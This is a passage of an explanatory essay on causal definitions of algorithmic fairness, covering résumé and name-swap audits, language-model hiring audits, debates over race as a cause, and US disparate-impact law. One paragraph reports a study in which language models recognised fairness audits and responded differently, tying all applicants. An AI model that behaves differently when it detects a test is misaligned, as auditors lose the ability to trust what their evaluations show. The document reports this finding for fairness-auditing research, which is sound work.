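Valério and colleagues also studied the Adult data, but with one procedure and repeated resampling. Without background knowledge, their results pointed to no discrimination, but with a lot of uncertainty. When they required sex, race, age and native country to come before the other variables, they found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

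This confidence covers only part of the uncertainty. Resampling shows how much a procedure's answer varies from sample to sample, but it does not test assumptions that the procedure makes every time. Suppose an analyst studies the version of the religion example where region explains everything, and assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that religion comes before income. The procedure will draw an incorrect arrow from religion to income in practically every sample.

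Background knowledge can create the same false confidence. In the simulation by Valério and colleagues, changing the protected attribute reversed about 58% of a logistic regression's unfavourable decisions (interval 50% to 67%) when they correctly required the attribute to come before the two features. When they instead forbade an arrow from the attribute to the first feature, the figure fell to 0.4% (interval 0% to 7%). An auditor who saw only one of these intervals would have little reason to doubt it.

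Comparing a learned graph with an expert's graph can help, but the expert may also be wrong. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to draw a graph for the records of 299 heart failure patients. Four learning procedures each found between 6 and 10 of the 27 links in the expert's graph. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with the graph learned by FCI, and the indirect effect also changed sign.

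These reversals are weak evidence, because with the expert's graph the standard deviations of both effects were above 39%, too large to determine the sign of either. The expert's graph also contained cycles, which standard causal graphs do not allow. The two graphs disagreed more clearly about the role of the other variables. All but one of the variables that carried an indirect effect in the expert's graph carried a spurious effect in FCI's, which can change whether an auditor considers a disparity discriminatory.

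Newer methods try to account for uncertainty about the graph without listing every possible graph, since ten variables already allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. It gives a test for whether the data determine a counterfactual quantity, and bounds on that quantity. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) learns a graph of clusters of variables, which is much easier to estimate than a graph of every variable. Like the standard fairness model, it does not specify the arrows within each group.

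### Is "undetermined" an acceptable finding?

*Causal Humility* argues that an auditor should be able to report that the evidence does not settle a causal question. The alternative is often to pick one graph and present its answer as fact, which would be easy to do with the results for COMPAS or Adult. But a bank or a court can do little with the word "undetermined" alone. *Causal Humility* asks auditors to say what remains unresolved, why it matters and what evidence could help. It proposes recording this on a "Causal Card", along with the assumptions behind each claim and the institution's decision.

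*Causal Humility* points out that an organization may play down uncertainty when it wants approval for a system and emphasize it when it wants to put off fixing one. An undetermined finding should therefore not count as a pass. If it did, a lender could protect itself by keeping poor records. If the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse, it may be right to restrict a system before anyone knows the cause of a disparity.

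For the bank's income score, a useful report could state the 40-point gap between married and unmarried borrowers as a fact, then give the possible effects of marriage with and without hidden common causes. It could also recommend collecting borrowers' incomes from before and after they married, which would help to show whether marriage affects income or income affects marriage.

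## What experiments and access to the predictor add

An auditor who can run the bank's program can learn things that no table of past borrowers contains. The auditor can enter an application, note the score, change one entry and run the program again. This shows whether the program responds to marital status, or a proxy for it, among its inputs. It does not show whether marital status influences the other inputs, such as income, in a way that nobody has accepted.

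### Changing the inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the values entered into the program. The two normally match, but in a test the auditor sets the entered values without changing the person's true features. The only causal fact the auditor needs is that the inputs determine the output. The auditor does not need to know whether marriage affects income, for example, because the test changes nobody's actual marital status or income.

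This test can reveal more than any observational criterion because the auditor can enter combinations that no real person has. In the profiling and wealth worlds, X1 = A + X2 for every borrower, so a program that reads X1 and a program that adds A to X2 give everyone the same score. If the auditor enters A = 1, X2 = 0.5 and X1 = −0.5, the first program returns −0.5 and the second returns 1.5. The auditor can therefore distinguish the two programs in the published proof for R*, even if the bank keeps its code secret. The test does not help with R~, because that program reads X2 in both worlds.

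The test also has to cover the whole process. If the bank buys a credit score from a company that used marital status to calculate it, changing the marital status on the bank's own form will not affect the purchased score.

### A program that passes every test

The bank's lending model uses only income and gives each borrower a score of 0.9 or 0.6. If an auditor changed the name and marital status of all 1,000 borrowers, no score would change. The auditor would then know that the graph contains an arrow from income to the score (X → R) and none from marital status to the score (A → R), but would still know nothing about the link between A and X. Unless people accept income as a resolving variable, the verdict on unresolved discrimination depends on whether marriage affects income.

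A program can also fail the test without exhibiting proxy discrimination. The employer's program described earlier adds back the three points that interviewers take off for a foreign-sounding name. Changing only the name in the program's input changes the score by three points, so the program fails. But when the interview mark changes with the name, the penalty and the correction cancel, so P(R | do(P = p)) is the same for every p. A program that ignored names would pass the test, even though its scores would still include the interviewers' penalty.

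Kilbertus and colleagues have a separate definition that comes closer to the input test. A predictor exhibits no individual proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p), X = x) = P(R | do(P = p′), X = x) for all x, p and p′.

Here the features stay at x while the name changes. For a program that reads only P and X, this is the same as changing one input and running it again. To also measure the name's influence through the interview, the employer would have to change the name earlier, for example by randomly assigning names to the files interviewers read. That experiment would reveal the three-point penalty, which the employer cannot identify from its ordinary records.

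### The résumé experiment

Researchers cannot rerun a human employer's decision on the same application, but they can send similar applications to many employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service.

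The researchers usually sent each employer four fictitious résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. The better ones had a little more experience and fewer employment gaps, and often listed extras such as honours or a certificate. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively White name to the other. They had chosen the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked in a survey that people associated them with the expected race. They then counted the calls and emails inviting applicants to an interview.

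| Callback rate | White names | African-American names |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,870 résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Higher quality | 10.79% | 6.70% |
| Lower quality | 8.50% | 6.19% |

The overall gap of 3.2 percentage points was as large as the effect of about eight more years of experience. Each résumé got its name by random draw, so a hidden difference in preparation cannot explain the gap, and Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study does not apply.

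Bertrand and Mullainathan also could not tell how many callbacks would have led to jobs, or at what pay, and they could not study jobs that people find through friends. Some employers may not have noticed the names. Their experiment identifies the effect of a name but does not establish how that effect relates to race.

### Name swaps with language models

Researchers have adapted this design to language models, which some employers now use to screen applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 6,000 real job postings, each with four pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

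GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, produced a yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White names. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a large experiment in which human employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

The individual pairs are more informative than the averages. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. An auditor can see a model's answers to the same application under both names, which is impossible with a human employer. Some of the differences may be noise, since a model's output can vary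 even on settings meant to make it repeatable. Others may reflect the particular names rather than race. Comparing pairs of White names would help to show how many differences occur even when race stays the same.

Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

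In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the format of the question matters. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. Twelve basic profiles in each field appeared under 40 names, and the models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the interval around it excluded gaps much larger than half a point. Appearing first in the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured on rankings.

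When Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank otherwise identical applicants, the models tied them all, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. Asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applicants also differed in quality, which disguised the test. An input test assumes that a program processes the auditor's applications the same way as real ones. This is safe to assume of a fixed formula, but not of a model that can detect an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing in one format does not show that a model would pass in another.

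Swapping names also leaves any other demographic clues in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies that found that models respond to dialect and that a résumé's prose can reveal demographic identity even without the name. An auditor could vary these clues too, but would still be testing only how the model responds to the text.

### Combining experiments

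*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that researchers who change only a name overlook how race and gender shape the things they hold fixed. In the US Supreme Court case Griggs v. Duke Power, for example, the company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs, whatever the employee's race. The rule would pass any test that changed only the employee's name. But many Black employees who could do the work had no diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the Court found the policy discriminatory.

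Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, propose an "iterated audit" that measures both kinds of influence. They began with an earlier experiment in which employers had rejected Black applicants for entry-level jobs more often than equally qualified White applicants. From its results they worked out how much experience each group would accumulate, and then asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés:

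- Set A had White names and the work experience typical of White applicants.
- Set B had Black names and the same distribution of experience as set A.
- Set C had Black names and the lower experience that results from the earlier rejections.

The managers rated set C about 0.2 standard deviations below set A. The difference between A and B, which is all that an ordinary name swap would measure, was small and not statistically significant. Almost all of the gap between A and C came from the difference in experience, even though the researchers had told the managers how that difference arose.

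An auditor could do the same with a program, using one experiment to measure how A changes the features and then running the program on the changed features to see how the score changes. The auditor still has to decide whether experience is a resolving variable. Bohren and colleagues make the equivalent choice when they decide which applicants count as equally qualified. In a later version of the paper, they apply the design to recommendation letters and find that differences in how letters describe men and women can disadvantage women in science and engineering jobs.

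Different institutions can use the same experiment to answer different questions. For an employer, the résumé experiment shows whether recruiters respond to names. For a lender that scores people by income, it is evidence about what affects income before the lender scores anyone, since people who get fewer interviews will probably earn less, though the experiment doesn't measure how much less.

### Natural experiments and randomized programmes

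Researchers can't randomly assign marriage or religion, but events sometimes approximate random assignment. Suppose a government announces that only couples who marry before the end of the year will qualify for a widow's pension, and many couples marry early as a result. If couples who narrowly qualify and couples who narrowly miss out are otherwise similar, comparing their later incomes would help show whether marriage affects income. The announcement must not affect income in any other way, for example if people work less because they expect a pension. Even then, the result would apply only to couples who married because of the announcement.

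Such events are rare. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention a study by Goldin and Rouse that compared how women fared in orchestra auditions before and after the auditions became blind. The comparison is valid only if nothing else affecting women's chances changed at the same time. It also would show only how the judges treated the women, not whether discrimination had already affected the women's training.

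Randomized programmes can test other arrows in the graph. A charity that gave money to randomly chosen borrowers could distinguish the profiling world from the wealth world, because the money would raise repayment only in the wealth world. With Y as the resolving variable, the result would determine whether R~ exhibits unresolved discrimination. The grants would have to be large enough to produce a detectable difference, and they would have to affect repayment in the same way as existing wealth does. The experiment would rule out only one of these two worlds, and the auditor would need other reasons to exclude further possibilities.

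### An auxiliary variable instead of an experiment

With enough assumptions, one more variable can sometimes identify a quantity that nobody recorded. Suppose a company wants to train a program on its past hiring decisions, Y, but suspects they were unfair. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the desert decision, Y*, as the decision each applicant deserved. They prove that the data determine the desert decision rule, P(Y* = 1 | X), under three main assumptions. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let Q be an auxiliary variable among the features, such as whether an application is of higher (1) or lower (0) quality.

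- Men and women with the same features are equally likely to deserve the job.
- The company never hires a woman who does not deserve the job and never refuses a man who does. It may refuse deserving women and hire undeserving men.
- Quality helps to predict who deserves the job, but among equally deserving people of the same sex, it does not affect the chance of unfair treatment.

All three apply among people with the same other features. An invented company shows how the method works.

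| Share hired | Lower quality | Higher quality |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 28% | 64% |
| Women | 15% | 45% |

The company refuses the same fraction of deserving women at both quality levels. Since it hires three times as many women at the higher level, three times as many applicants must deserve the job there. It also hires the same fraction of undeserving men at both levels. Since it refuses half as many men at the higher level (36% instead of 72%), half as many applicants must be undeserving. If t is the share of lower-quality applicants who deserve the job, then

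1 − 3t = (1 − t) / 2,

so t = 0.2. The deserving shares are therefore 20% and 60%. The company refused a quarter of the deserving women and hired a tenth of the undeserving men.

Without the quality column, this would be impossible. If half the applicants of each sex were of higher quality, the records would show only that the company hired 46% of men and 30% of women. Perhaps 46% of applicants deserved the job and the company refused a third of the deserving women. Or perhaps 30% deserved it and the company hired 23% of the undeserving men. With quality recorded, there are four hiring rates and four unknowns. If h(a, q) is the share hired in group a at quality q, the share who deserve the job is

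t(q) = h(0, q) × [h(1, 1) − h(1, 0)] / {h(0, 1) × [1 − h(1, 0)] − h(0, 0) × [1 − h(1, 1)]}.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, with résumé quality as the auxiliary variable. They estimated that 1.6% of résumés received a different decision from the one they deserved, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.4%. Most of the unfairness was discrimination against applicants with Black names, and it was concentrated among those applying to be sales representatives.

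The third assumption is doubtful here. Zhang and colleagues defend it by noting that employers never saw the quality label. But employers did see the experience and skills that determined a résumé's label, and these may have affected how strongly they discriminated. If the assumption held, and one ignored the other features, higher quality would raise callbacks by at least as large a proportion for Black names as for White names. Instead, it raised them by 8% for Black names and 27% for White names. Chance or the other features could explain this difference, so the result doesn't refute the assumption, but it gives the assumption little support.

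More data would not correct the error caused by a false assumption. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the company broke the second assumption in 10% of the relevant cases. The 95% intervals contained the true amount of unfairness only 85% of the time with 2,000 people and 84% with 4,000. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking how much the answer changes as each assumption becomes less accurate.

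The desert decision rule doesn't use A, so it would pass a name-swap test. But under the first assumption, differences in education and experience count as deserved, however they arose. Someone who accepted education and experience as resolving variables would have no further objection, but anyone else would still need to know how race or sex had influenced those features.

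## Whether race or sex can be a cause, and who decides what is acceptable

Asking how race or sex influenced a person's education assumes that race and sex can be causes, and calling that influence acceptable is a moral or legal judgement. The definition of unresolved discrimination relies on both the assumption and the judgement, because it needs arrows out of the protected attribute A and a list of resolving variables, and neither can be derived from data alone.

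### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. A drug qualifies, because a doctor can give it to a patient or withhold it. Holland thought race and sex do not, because a person whose race or sex changed would no longer be the same person. On this view, saying that someone did well in an exam because she is a woman can only mean that women did better than men on average. A causal graph would have no arrows out of race or sex, so no predictor, even one that rejected every woman, could exhibit unresolved discrimination by race or sex.

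The objection does not apply to every protected attribute. People marry, divorce and change religion, so it leaves the lending example intact.

For race, Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that the experiment does not have to be feasible. Researchers may not force people to smoke, for example, but we understand what that experiment would involve. Weinberger thinks the real difficulty is whether it makes sense to vary race while a person's other properties stay the same. If two groups differed in every respect, we could not tell whether group membership caused an outcome or was merely evidence of it.

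The imagined change also has to match the complaint. Weinberger mentions a thought experiment in which scientists alter a fetus's genes so that the child will belong to a different race. Someone an employer rejected last week is probably not asking whether they would have got the job after a completely different life, in which they might never have applied. But a path from race through schooling to the decision does concern a whole life. The arrows from race to schooling and from race to the decision therefore refer to different changes, although both start at A.

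### Features that are part of sex or race

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the debate about manipulation focuses on the wrong question. Even if we could change a person's race, she argues, race would not be a separate trait that we could switch while everything else stayed the same.

Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on pedestrians would misunderstand the society, because people step aside for the Royal's position in the social order, which the cape only marks.

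Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. Take the structural equations for Berkeley, where A is sex, X is department choice and R is the admission decision:

X = f(A, N₁) and R = g(A, X, N₂).

An intervention on X replaces the first equation and leaves the second unchanged. This assumes modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change without affecting the others. Without modularity, the calculations of direct and indirect effects lose their meaning.

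Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for social categories, and their first example is religion. They think attending Mass is part of what Catholicism is, just as August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, so neither being Catholic nor attending Mass causes the other. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something different, and we could not assume that being Catholic would still have its other effects.

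They make the same argument about mathematics and sex. People in our society associate mathematics with men, and that association is part of what being a man or a woman means socially. An analyst who draws the arrow A → X can ask how committees would treat women if as many women as men applied to mathematical departments. But being a woman would mean something different in that society, and committees might respond to it differently, so the answer might not show whether Berkeley's actual committees discriminated.

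They also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but no law forbids it. If earlobes came to determine which subjects people were encouraged to study, we might want such a law. The social patterns that justify protecting people from sex discrimination are the same ones that a causal graph shows as separate effects of sex.

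If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, Definition 1 has a serious problem. When X is part of A, there is no arrow A → X, so X does not lie on a directed path from A and cannot be a resolving variable. On their view, selecting applicants by department is a way of acting on sex. They do not conclude that this is always wrong, but they think the distinction between direct and indirect effects cannot be used to determine when it is.

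The objection is stronger for some features than for others. Stereotypes about mathematics are plausibly part of what gender means, but it is much less plausible that a blood-test reading is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that an individual Catholic can reject the Pope's authority without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, an auditor who asks how a program would treat one woman if she applied to a different department does not change the social category. The objection is stronger when the imagined change would affect everyone in the category, as when an auditor asks what would happen if all women made the choices men make.

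### Replies that change the question

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can change this perception by changing the name on a résumé. But as Weinberger points out, perceived race cannot simply replace A in a graph that includes qualifications, because what an employer perceives today cannot have affected an applicant's schooling. Greiner and Rubin's approach therefore covers discrimination by the decision-maker but leaves out any causal path through the applicant's earlier life.

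The distinction that Kilbertus and colleagues draw between an attribute and its proxies has a similar limit. Their proxy test changes only the name, so it would still make sense if race were not a cause of anything. But unresolved discrimination is defined by causal paths that start from the protected attribute A, so the proxy test checks for something different. Kilbertus and colleagues also have to explain why a name counts as a proxy for race, and they do so with an arrow from the attribute to the name, which treats race as a cause.

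VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, suggest reading the "effect of race" as the inequality that would remain if people of different races had the same socioeconomic conditions early in life. They explain in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that this requires no imagined intervention on race itself. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 grow up in comfortable homes, and a lender approves people at these rates:

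| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable home | 80% | 70% |
| Poor home | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone | 71% | 49% |

If 70% of group 0 had grown up in comfortable homes too, the lender would approve 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61% of them. The gap would shrink from 22 points to 10, provided no hidden variable influences both childhood conditions and approval. This estimate would help a government decide whether to spend money on poor families. It would not show whether the remaining 10 points came from the lender, from schools or from something else, so it does not answer the question in Definition 1. VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of things such as skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and culture, so we would have to imagine changing all of them.

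### Replies that keep race as a cause

In his own proposal, Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth more than near-perfect copies, so the value of authenticity is a social construct. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could relabel an original as a forgery and see how much buyers offer. This would show the effect of authenticity on price, even though being authentic is not the same as being labeled authentic.

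In the same way, Weinberger treats race as a social status that people recognize by signals such as names. An experimenter changes the signal to what it would have been had the person's race been different. The path A → signal → R stays in the graph, and the experiment measures influence along it. Sometimes researchers can block the signal instead of changing it. Grogger and Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark.

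The method works less well when there are many signals. A group of academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction does not show that viewers had treated Clinton fairly, because people may judge a smile differently in a man. A better test would also change the smile, and then perhaps the voice and the gestures. Weinberger accepts that when the list of things to change has no end, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes the same as asking how people treat male and female politicians in general.

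Weinberger's reply preserves more of Definition 1 than the others do. It still treats race as a cause, keeps the paths, and requires people to decide which paths are acceptable. But the method tests only the paths through recognizable signals and offers no way to test the arrow from race to qualifications, which Weinberger includes in the same graph.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that names, universities and neighbourhoods can all be signals of race without any of them being part of it. They instead use two causal models, one more detailed than the other. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. The detailed model can contain exact shades such as crimson and cyan, and the simpler one only red and blue. Red does not cause crimson, but we can still say the bird pecked because the object was red. Similarly, the detailed model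 can contain names, ancestry and education, while the simpler one contains race. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these details to put the person in another racial category.

This gives a definite answer only if every way of changing the category has about the same effect. Changing crimson to cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing scarlet to turquoise. But changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may not have the same effect on callbacks as changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues say that combining such effects into one number depends partly on what we think makes discrimination wrong. Their approach answers the claim that race cannot be a cause, but it does not restore Definition 1 as written, because if education is part of race, it is no longer a variable on a path from race. The auditor has to decide which parts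 of race to change and which to hold fixed, rather than which variables on the path are resolving.

### What to hold fixed

The US Supreme Court faced this choice in 2020 in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which an employer had fired a man for being gay. Let A be the employee's sex and B the sex of the people the employee is attracted to. The employer fires anyone for whom A = B.

The majority held B fixed and found sex discrimination, because a woman attracted to men would have kept the job. The dissenters held sexual orientation fixed and found no sex discrimination, because the employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women. The disagreement did not depend on how the employer made decisions. Under Definition 1, the dissenters treated sexual orientation as a resolving variable and the majority did not.

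*What is perceived when race is perceived* (2024), a later paper by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, accepts that researchers can test for discrimination. But it argues that any such test assumes a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely defend either. People supply the theory of fair treatment when they choose resolving variables.

### Department choice at Berkeley

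If Berkeley's committees ignored sex, the verdict on discrimination depends only on whether department choice is a resolving variable. Many people would accept it as one if women simply preferred literature to engineering, but few would if women avoided engineering because its departments were known for treating them badly. The verdict would differ between these two cases even though the graph and all the admission figures would be the same.

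Unequal funding is harder to see in the graph. Bickel and colleagues noted that the fields women entered were generally more crowded and less well funded. In the earlier example, two departments admitted 60% and 20% of their applicants, and the admission rates for men and women differed by 24 percentage points. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the first department has 600 places for 800 men and 200 women, and the second has 200 places for 200 men and 800 women.

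If the university gave each department 400 places, both would admit 40% of their applicants and the gap would disappear, without any applicant choosing differently. The graph's variables describe individual applicants, so the number of places is not one of them. It is built into the equation that gives the chance of admission to each department. Someone looking only at the path A → X → R might attribute the gap to women's choices, even though the university created it by deciding how many places to fund. If administrators gave the second department fewer places because women applied there, treating department choice as resolving would excuse deliberate discrimination.

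Two people can agree about all the causes and still disagree about whether there is discrimination. Suppose both believe that schools taught girls less mathematics, that women therefore avoided mathematical departments, and that the university had nothing to do with it. One thinks a university is responsible only for its own conduct, so she accepts department choice as a reason for the difference in admissions. The other thinks a public university should not pass on the effects of unequal schooling, so he rejects it. Applying Definition 1 correctly, she finds no unresolved discrimination and he finds some. Evidence could change their minds only if it revealed something new, such as advertising that discouraged women.

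### Business necessity

American employment law has a procedure for settling similar disagreements. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Courts have also applied it to disparate impact, as in the *Griggs* case about high school diplomas. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct effect of A. In disparate-impact cases, they treat business necessity as the legal counterpart to the choice of resolving variables.

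Others relate the law to causal paths differently. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) says that limiting both direct and indirect effects can express the idea of disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the direct effect does not fully account for Title VII, because a worker can win by showing that sex was one motivating factor among several.

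A disparate-impact case has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

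The first step concerns the effect of the practice, not the effect of race or sex on people's qualifications. In *Griggs*, the Court did not need a complete account of why fewer Black employees had diplomas. Similarly, the bank's income rule creates a 40-point gap in approvals between married and unmarried borrowers, whether marriage affects income or income affects marriage. An investigation of this kind can therefore begin even when the data do not show which affects the other.

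The third step has no equivalent in Definition 1. A resolving variable clears every path it blocks, even if another feature would predict equally well and exclude fewer women. The law also has a rule for inconclusive evidence, which is that the side with the burden of proof loses. In 1989 the Supreme Court placed the burden of persuasion about business justification on workers, and in 1991 Congress moved it to employers. The same inconclusive evidence about a job requirement could therefore produce opposite results before and after 1991.

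### The law in 2026

The federal government has withdrawn much of its support for disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 an executive order made these claims a low priority for agencies, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The law firm Ogletree lists similar rules that the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor issued between May and July 2026.

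On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the existing Title VII guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so pressure them to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact should count only when it suggests that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. A disparity would then serve as evidence of a hidden arrow A → R, and employers would no longer have to justify the disparity itself.

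The opinion also makes business necessity much easier to establish. An employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Under the 1978 guidelines, a test with an adverse impact counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it. An aptitude test with the same effect on hiring could therefore be unacceptable by default under the guidelines but acceptable by default under the opinion.

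Neither the executive order nor the opinion changes the statute. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state laws. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a lawsuit challenging the EEOC's policy of closing such cases, and suggests that private claims may increasingly target electronic hiring tools. Courts will have to decide whether to accept the government's narrower reading of business necessity.

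### The cost of causal constraints

A college that had settled these questions could require every admission decision to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what a college would lose by doing so. In their example, a college can admit a fixed share of applicants and knows only each applicant's race and test score. Race influences education, which influences both preparation for college and the score. The college wants to graduate more of its students and to admit a more diverse class.

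For several causal definitions, including counterfactual fairness, they proved that the resulting policy is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated". In the example, this means another policy would produce both more graduates and more diversity. Under counterfactual fairness, the college even has to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are two groups, 0 and 1, and two possible scores, high and low, and that every applicant might have had either score if their race had been different. Let d(a, t) be the chance of admission for someone in group a with score t. Counterfactual fairness requires d(1, high) to equal the average chance that high-scoring applicants in group 1 would have had in group 0. This is a weighted average of d(0, high) and d(0, low), with both weights positive. Each of the other three chances must likewise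 equal a weighted average of the two chances in the other group. The largest of the four is therefore an average of two chances that are no larger than it, so both must equal it. The fourth chance is an average of those same two, so all four are equal.

The argument depends on uncertainty about what each applicant's score would have been. If race added a fixed number of points to everyone's score, the college could subtract those points and rank applicants by the result. But with no resolving variables, Definition 1 would still lead to equal admission chances, because the college may use neither race nor the score, which race influences. If people accept the score as a resolving variable, the college can rank applicants by score, but it cannot use race to increase diversity or to judge what a score means for someone who had fewer opportunities.

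One objection is that a policy is "dominated" only for people who judge policies by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong to treat applicants differently by race, whatever the consequences, may prefer the policy with fewer graduates and less diversity. The policies with better results in the example can also use race directly, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

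*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the result and proposes measuring how decisions affect people's lives instead of how race affects decisions. In the admissions example, a range of undominated policies are perfectly fair by this measure, so fairness does not require choosing a dominated policy. However, the measure does not show whether race influenced the decision through an unacceptable path.

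Nilforoshan and colleagues' result also concerns constraints on decisions, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues treat unresolved discrimination as a reason for further scrutiny. A college could look for unresolved paths without promising to remove them all from its admissions rule. If it found that race affected scores through access to test preparation, it could pay for preparation courses and keep using the test.
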